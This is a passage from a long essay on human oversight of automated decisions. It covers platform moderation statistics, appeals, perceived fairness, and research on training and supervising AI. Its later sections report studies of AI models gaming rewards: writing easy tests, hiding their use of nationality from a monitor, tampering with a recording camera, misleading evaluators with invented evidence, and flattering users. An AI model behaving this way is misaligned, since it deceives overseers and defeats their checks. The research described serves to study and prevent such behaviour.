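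The share of decisions made without a person is less certain. The Act requires platforms to record each restriction in a public database and to publish summary reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The database contained 630 million entries. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked almost all its entries as manual, which the researchers find implausible because it usually acted on the day the post appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. A regulator therefore can't use the database to compare posts that a person reviewed with posts that no one reviewed.

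The reports also include the platforms' own estimates of how accurate their automated systems are. *Precision* is the share of posts flagged by the system that break the rules, so low precision means many wrongful removals. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, so low recall means many harmful posts stay up.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
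| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook also reported an overall accuracy that rounds to 100%. Its system could still miss almost half of all violations, because violations are rare. If 10 posts in 100,000 break the rules and the system misses five, it still classifies 99.995% of posts correctly. YouTube's recall almost certainly measures something different from TikTok's, because otherwise YouTube's software would find only about one in 670 violating posts. The platforms apparently count in different ways, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

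The Act also requires accuracy figures for each official EU language, which would show whether Slovak or Maltese speakers get worse protection than English speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language.

### Who appeals, and what outside bodies find

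A 30% reversal rate covers only the decisions people appeal, so it isn't the platforms' error rate across all decisions. People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate up. But many people with a good case don't appeal either, as with welfare and insurance decisions, so the number of reversals understates the number of mistakes. Platforms also decide these appeals themselves, and *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats the rulings of outside bodies as evidence that platforms uphold some decisions they should reverse, which makes the undercount worse. It adds that these bodies handle few cases, from people who chose to bring them.

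Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and about half were within its remit. It made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of these, the platform had not supplied the post or account content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as overturned would give an overturn rate of 88%. In the 2,907 cases where staff saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

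| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The second row covers mistakes that hurt the people a post attacks, which are rarely visible. Staff disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases where it had left up a post reported as hate speech. But three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up, roughly half of those the Centre examined. Such groups choose examples they think clearly break the rules, so the 70% rate doesn't show how often platforms wrongly dismiss an ordinary report. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never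 assessed.

Winning a dispute often changed nothing. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases among those 1,000 in which the platform acted on the ruling. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many comparing Black players to monkeys. By the time the Centre published its report, it had examined 20 of them and found that all 20 broke the rules, but several were still online. In another case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though it was blurred as the rules require. The photographer took the case to the Centre in December 2025, and Facebook restored the picture in March 2026, presumably too late for it to reach most of its potential audience.

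RTÉ (2025) reports that platforms pay the Centre a fee for each case, so the Centre also has a financial interest in handling more cases. This is a reason for another body to re-examine a sample of its cases, though it doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta created and funds, takes a small number of cases that raise wider questions, so a high overturn rate among them would be weak evidence about Meta's everyday decisions. The Board influences Meta mainly by recommending changes to the rules. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and finds that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74%, a judgement for which the Board requires proof from Meta. Meta's own figure, 80% of 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, is higher partly because it includes recommendations that Meta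 has only agreed to assess for feasibility.

Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29% after a recommendation in a Board decision about Iranian protests, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Some of the rise might reflect events in Iran rather than the new rule. A single policy change can restore more speech than thousands of successful appeals because it also covers people who would never have appealed.

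### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta cut back on automated moderation, the opposite of what YouTube had done in 2020. Meta had been removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal content and severe violations but relied more on users' reports for lesser ones. It also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing content, and sometimes added more layers of review.

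Meta says these steps halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that the number of mistakes falls partly because Meta looks for fewer violations. If a platform makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, and then drops a random half of them, it will make about 75 mistakes but be no more accurate.

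Precision is harder to improve in this way. Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of its removals, so the estimate does not depend on who appeals. Meta acknowledges in *Precision metric* that the labellers sometimes make mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives global precision of more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is at best a modest improvement on the estimate for December 2024.

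Meta tracks harmful content by estimating its *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and that of violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
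| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training for the reviewers who label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The reported prevalence tripled, but it isn't clear how much of that increase viewers experienced, because Meta changed its measuring methods during the period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a further change, the use of AI to help estimate prevalence. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, and a post that the new rules allow doesn't count as a violation, however much it hurts someone.

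Prevalence is also a poor measure of harm to the person a post attacks. A cruel post about a schoolgirl that only 30 classmates see barely affects prevalence, but it may hurt her more than a violent film clip hurts any of its million viewers. The figures support Meta's claim that it made fewer mistakes against people who post, but they don't show that the people attacked in posts were no worse off. Meta also changed its thresholds, software and layers of review at the same time, so the figures can't show how much the extra human review contributed.

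### Replacing moderators with AI

Meta has since begun replacing many of its reviewers with AI. In March, it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of outside contractors within a few years (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as both platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

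In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will use an AI system only after the system has consistently outperformed the company's current methods, which already combine software and people. This is a sensible test. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) quotes in full a later statement that gives averages of 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more violations found.

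If these averages hold in daily use, posters and the people they might harm are better off on the whole. But Meta doesn't break the averages down by language. The company says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this is a measure of coverage, not accuracy. An AI could make 20% fewer mistakes in English and 20% more in Amharic and still look better on average, because far more posts are in English.

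*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the company's AI moderation systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. The employees see individual failures that an average can hide, but watching colleagues lose their jobs may also affect their views. A monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase may partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't show which takedowns were wrong.

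These staff cuts make it hard to judge the AI by itself. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their members. One employee said users with complicated cases now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help. A platform could improve its first decisions and still leave wronged users worse off if it made the remaining mistakes harder to correct. Software can also fail for many people at once. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed.

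### The harm to moderators

Content moderation can injure the reviewer, which reviewing benefit claims rarely does. Moderators may spend whole shifts watching beatings, suicides and the abuse of children. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a doctor in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor. Those people were suing Meta and the contractor, so their diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

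Platforms have sent much of their content moderation to poorer countries, where it pays badly. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) calls this "outsourced trauma", but also warns that cutting safety teams will endanger people in countries where online abuse has led to violence. Both concerns are reasonable. A moderator in Nairobi who no longer has to watch footage of murders may also lose their income, and a family elsewhere may be attacked because nobody who understood the language saw a threat.

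Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of graphic content that the remaining moderators see. Meta plans to give AI the repetitive review of such content, which should help them. But in 2025 it also began using AI to remove harmless posts from the review queue, so that moderators could focus on posts more likely to break the rules. If one post in five in a moderator's queue is violent and the rest are harmless, removing half of the harmless ones raises the violent share to one in three. A moderator who works at the same pace will then see two-thirds more violent posts in a shift.

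Because human review harms moderators, it needs a stronger justification. Having a moderator check a machine's decision on a video of a killing may be worth it if the video could be evidence of a war crime that the machine would delete. It is much harder to justify if the machine is already right and the moderator's approval only completes a record.

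## Surveys and interviews with affected people

Researchers can use error rates to tell whether a reviewer changed a decision, but they have to ask the people affected whether they felt heard or understood the reasons. Most researchers have instead asked members of the public to imagine a decision, and far fewer have interviewed people who experienced one. Neither group can always tell whether a decision was right, so their answers measure how fair a process seems, which may differ from how well it protects the people affected.

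### What makes a decision seem fair

Research on *procedural justice* examines how people judge the way an authority reached a decision, separately from the decision itself. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tom Tyler, an American psychologist who did much to establish the field, analysed interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their sense of fairness depended on whether officials seemed honest and tried to be fair, whether people could state their case, whether the decision was good, and whether somebody could correct a mistake. Tyler's work also stresses respectful treatment and clear reasons.

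An approval step by itself gives affected people little chance to be heard. A reviewer in a housing office, for example, may approve a refusal without ever speaking to the tenant. A right of appeal gives people a better chance. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a paper on contesting AI decisions, reports research finding that people see a process as fairer if they have a legitimate way to contest the decision, and see an appeal as fairer if it is decided by someone who didn't make the original decision.

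### Human judges and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans, sampled to represent the national population, to read about a man named John who loses a legal case in which he sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, release on bail or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision-maker's reasoning was easy to follow. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

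| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithms by about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. A hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about as much, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both would still have been rated fairer than the algorithm.

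Chen and colleagues also estimated why participants preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the sense that John had a voice for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, people prefer a human judge largely because they expect better decisions, and evidence about accuracy could change their minds.

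The experiments compared a human alone with a machine alone, so they don't show what people think of a reviewer who approves a machine's recommendation. Their participants were also all American, which is typical of the field. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Twenty-three took place in the United States, and only one each in South Korea and China. Eleven concerned criminal justice. This is a narrow basis for predicting what a Polish job seeker or a family in Somalia would consider fair.

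### The reviewer's place in the process

Experiments that include a human reviewer have produced conflicting results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan application. Explaining the decision improved participants' ratings of the information the applicant received, and a right to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. An exploratory analysis suggested that oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Some participants' comments also showed a conflict between involving a person and getting a quick decision.

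In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people in richer countries to imagine a city using AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's assessment led directly to a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged a property and a civil servant decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the process with the civil servant much fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated it more competent and better intentioned, though its average goodwill rating was still negative, at −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for the AI alone.

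Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's role explains the difference. In the loan experiment, a machine made the decisions and a person checked cases where its confidence was low, while in the rental experiment a person made the decisions using a machine's recommendations. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the two roles against each other, and the experiments also differed in subject and in how they measured opinions. A housing office could describe the same approval step as an official deciding with a computer's help or as a computer deciding with an official's approval. Tenants might find the first description more reassuring even though the official did the same work.

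Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied the person's role more widely, from deciding alone to being unable to overturn the algorithm. The imagined decisions were about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Participants thought decisions were fairest when people used an algorithm but remained highly involved, according to a summary of a talk by Langenbach.

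A larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that very little human involvement may be enough to close the perceived fairness gap between human and machine decisions. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even when the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to an earlier abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the study compared a brief review with a thorough one, and even the brief review closed the gap.

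These findings are compatible if people care whether a reviewer can change the result but pay little attention to how carefully the reviewer uses that power. Both affect people's outcomes, as Cigna's batch denials showed.

### The influence of a favourable result

People also tend to think a process is fair when it gives them what they want. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang and colleagues told online workers, at random, that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, and the result affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was biased against some demographic groups. The researchers also told some workers that a person would consider the algorithm's decisions case by case, but according to Yurrita and colleagues, this did not detectably improve perceived fairness.

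A simple satisfaction survey is a poor test of an approval step because people are more likely to call a process fair when they get the result they wanted. Suppose 80% of successful benefit applicants and 30% of unsuccessful ones call the process fair, whether or not an official reviews their case. If reviewers raise the share of successful applications from 60% to 70%, the share of all applicants who call the process fair rises from 60% to 65%, even though review changed neither group's opinion of the process. An agency would learn more by comparing reviewed and unreviewed applicants who received the same result. Chen and colleagues did this in their 2022 experiments, in which the person affected always lost.

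In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, so having people make the decision was not enough to make it seem legitimate. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

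In another moderation experiment, by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the forms of appeal tested made automated decisions seem fairer, according to Yurrita and colleagues. This conflicts with the loan experiment, in which a right to contest did help. Users who doubt that a platform will consider their appeal may see little value in making one, whereas participants in the loan experiment only read that an appeal was available.

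### What people want besides approval

National surveys give a broader picture of opinion, though they also mostly ask about hypothetical uses. In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked more than 4,000 British adults what would make them more comfortable with AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. In the institutes' next survey, published in 2025, 72% chose laws and regulations. The surveys asked about appeals, so these figures don't show how many people want a human to approve every decision beforehand.

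People with more at stake give more specific answers. Before their rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists. Twenty judged the AI system's integrity partly by the basis for its decisions, and they wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken. Eight thought civil servants could correct the AI's errors. One wanted to "talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of", which an official who only approves letters would not provide. These people could plausibly face such a system, but they had to imagine it because Amsterdam had not put it into use.

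Dealing with child protection services can make families less trusting of the people who make the decisions. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown et al., 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency staff and service providers, so its findings don't describe parents alone. Distrust of the existing system was a major reason participants were uncomfortable with algorithms. A parent who believes caseworkers have treated the family unfairly has little reason to feel safer because a caseworker must approve the algorithm's recommendation.

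People who need public services may be unable to use a right of appeal without help. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people pursued claims to land in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Applicants often relied on lawyers, charity workers and other intermediaries to deal with officials. Karusala and colleagues recommend that a system offer to put applicants in touch with someone, instead of only printing contact details. They also suggest that an algorithm request more information when a case is close to the cut-off, which could prevent a wrongful refusal and spare the applicant an appeal.

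People who received Robodebt letters, and Michigan claimants such as Martin, also lacked this kind of help. A staffed telephone line, a clear statement of the mismatch and a deadline for resolving disputes would have given them much of what they needed, even if no human had approved the original decision. Reasons show claimants which document to send. Henning and Langenbach also found, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, that reasons make a decision seem fairer.

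An appeal can't undo the harm to survivors of air strikes. People had approved both of the strikes described here, but that approval gave the families none of the things they later asked for. Emal Ahmadi, whose three-year-old daughter died in the Kabul strike of August 2021, told the Associated Press that an apology was not enough. He wanted the United States to find and punish those responsible, pay compensation and help members of his family move abroad. A brother of Luul Dahir Mohamed, who died with her daughter in Somalia in 2018, told Nick Turse of The Intercept that the Americans had never given the family a reason or an apology. Journalists chose whom to interview, so these interviews don't show how common each demand is among survivors.

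Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses a system and neglects the person subject to the decision. Ji proposes asking whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision, and calls for institutions to repair the opportunities people lose when such decisions go wrong. This requires more than correcting a record, since a tenant who loses her home and later receives the six months of housing benefit she was owed still needs somewhere to live.

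### Reassurance without protection

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. AlgoSoc argues that reviewers often perform symbolic or legal functions that distract from the harm a system causes. Such oversight could also discourage people from contesting decisions, since *Fair and Responsible AI* notes that people's opinion of a procedure can affect whether they challenge its results.

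Suppose a housing office wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants, and 20% of them, or 200, appeal successfully. The office then adds a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each case and catches 50 of the 1,000 errors. The refusal letters now state that an official has examined the application, and only 14% of the remaining 950 tenants, or 133, appeal. If all of them win, the reviewer and the appeals together correct 183 errors. That leaves 17 more tenants wrongly refused than before, even though the reviewer made no new errors and more tenants may consider the process fair.

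Nobody seems to have measured whether people appeal less when they are told that an official reviewed their case. An agency could test this by mentioning the review in a random selection of its refusal letters, keeping the review itself the same, and comparing how many people in each group appeal and how many win. If the mention discouraged people with good cases, the agency could state in every letter how long the official spent on the case and whether they contacted the applicant.

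## Evidence from training AI models and approving the actions of AI agents

"Process" has two meanings in discussions of AI oversight. Under a process standard, an inspector asks whether a person approved each decision of a system in use. *Process supervision* is a training method in which a person or a program judges each step of a model's work, and training makes the steps judged good more likely. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result. A benefits agency could buy a model trained by either method and use it with or without an official who approves its decisions.

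Research on training is still relevant to human approval of AI agents' actions, because it shows what happens when people judge individual steps, when they judge results, and when a system learns what people tend to approve.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a parking permit costs £2 a day and a model has to work out the price for two days. It adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them and answers £4. Outcome supervision gives the model full reward because the answer is right, while process supervision marks the addition as a mistake. A model that keeps adding will answer £7 instead of £10 for a five-day permit. Outcome supervision would also correct the habit if the training included enough five-day problems, but in many kinds of work nobody can check enough final results.

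In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the process an AI system follows, partly because the results of long tasks, such as research or policy planning, arrive late or never, while people can often judge the short steps. They also argued that a system trained on results will eventually earn good ratings in whatever way is easiest, including ways its developers would reject. But they conceded that training a whole system for one measured result almost always improves that measure, which gives developers a strong reason to do it.

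Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on grade-school arithmetic. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. Some versions also used a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions, to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Human annotators then checked the reasoning behind right answers for mistakes.

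| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

On 1,000 problems, the models in the first two rows would differ by 12 right answers, but about 150 of the first model's right answers would come from faulty reasoning, compared with about 90 of the second's. In one solution, the model correctly found that a man used six face masks a day, then doubled the figure because "there are 2 days in a day", which gave the right answer of 12 masks for two days. The reasoning figures are rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if mistakes count only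 when both annotators saw them, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also let the system decline the 30% of problems on which it was least confident. The error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction, compared with about threefold for the model trained only on final answers. An office that wants to send only uncertain cases to a person may therefore benefit from a model trained on steps, because its confidence better predicts its errors.

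Outcome supervision probably looks better in arithmetic than it would in other tasks. Wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards right steps too. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured result, for example when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions from a model based on GPT-4, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step was right, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. Choosing the solution with the highest score solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer science and maths exam questions, this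 method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

Safety methods often make a model less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative alignment tax because process supervision, the method they consider safer, also led to more correct final answers. However, they tested only how well a reward model picks solutions. They didn't use its rewards to train the model that solves the problems, so the experiment doesn't show how a model behaves after such training.

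### Approval without hindsight

Judging each step is not enough if the training also rewards a step for what it makes possible later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a method that removes this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its own reward plus the rewards for all later actions, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ and so on, add up to a high total. MONA trains the action only on *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action led to.

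Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and gets more reward the more tests the program passes. If the tests are thorough, the overseer gives them 0.9, but the program earns only 0.6. If they are easy, the overseer gives them 0.8 and the program earns 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's reward for the tests, so it favours thorough tests, by 0.9 to 0.8.

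Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA but worse programs, according to tests that were not used in training. Both methods used the same ratings.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but the researchers found that the decisions still depended on nationality when they changed only that detail. Under MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without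 using it. An official reading one rewritten application at a time would probably have missed the discrimination too. In a third, much simpler experiment, an agent could interfere with a camera that recorded its work, and MONA removed the incentive to do so.

The protection depends on approving each step without using its results. Nationality influenced the decisions again in a variant of the loan experiment where Farquhar and colleagues let a second, fixed model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the first step.

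MONA also stops a model from learning good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA doesn't help when a single action deceives the overseer, as when a model tells users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. In January 2025, they didn't recommend it for existing systems, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways.

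The experiments also differ from human oversight in practice. Other models or formulas, rather than people, supplied the approvals, and the researchers told the coding model to program badly so that training had something to improve. The experiments are better evidence for the claim about incentives than for how a tired or hurried human overseer would perform.

### What developers reward in 2026

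Developers now commonly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a form of outcome supervision, when a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or code that must pass tests. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), part of the appeal is avoiding a trained reward model that judges steps, because the model it supervises can learn to exploit its mistakes. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches by checking individual steps with formal verification tools. For agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, so researchers estimate its value from the eventual result, which MONA does not allow.

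Programs cannot check the answers to many tasks, such as summarising long documents or weighing competing values, so developers need a person or another model to approve them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the drawbacks of relying on such approval by training a model on maths problems without using the correct answers. A weaker model acted as judge, and the model in training earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution.

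| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's approval | 72.6% |
| The judge's approval after reading a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

The gap between the first and last rows is modest. It is more worrying that, with the judge alone, approval kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising approval and could not have known when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The critic had a similar purpose to the challenger whom the Kabul strike review recommended. It needed a length cap, because without one it won almost every time by writing more. Checkable rewards also had a drawback, because the reward gained on practice problems carried over to new ones less fully than it did with a judge.

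A result that is easy to measure may be the wrong one to reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misconduct such as fabrication increased substantially when researchers rewarded models only for changing the beliefs of people or other receivers. Guidance on acceptable strategies, a stronger starting model and a reward that considered how the persuasion worked improved both conduct and persuasiveness. Outcome supervision therefore differs from an outcome standard, because a developer may reward a change in belief that can leave the persuaded person worse off.

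### When approval becomes the target

Much of chatbot training uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the chatbot can learn to give answers that look right even when they are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 experienced readers to judge small models' answers about long passages within three minutes, and ten student programmers to judge the models' programs within ten minutes. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more often correct. The evaluators also accepted many more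 wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The catch rate, the measure used for reviewers, fell from 59% to 35% in the first row. Training had made wrong answers more consistent and given them more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Laziness doesn't explain the fall, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

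A later check casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reran part of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reading model had received passages cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had not received the passages at all. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing. In one of the reading settings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they supplied the full passages and used a newer model.

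They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they changed several things at once. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to win approval, but they are poor evidence of how often standard training has this effect. ICLR Blogposts agrees that the risk exists in general and notes that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

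OpenAI described such a case in 2025. In late April, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Users' approval in the trial was misleading evidence about whether the model was good for them.

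Mitchell and colleagues fear a similar loop when users approve AI agents' actions. A tired user might approve a plan because it is short and confidently worded. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, further training could produce more plans that are easy to skim, and users would examine them even less. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it. They recommend that, before using approvals for training, developers compare them with independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

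### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software. Coding agents often ask their user to approve each command. This makes the user a human in the loop, but a command may affect other people, for example by deleting customers' records.

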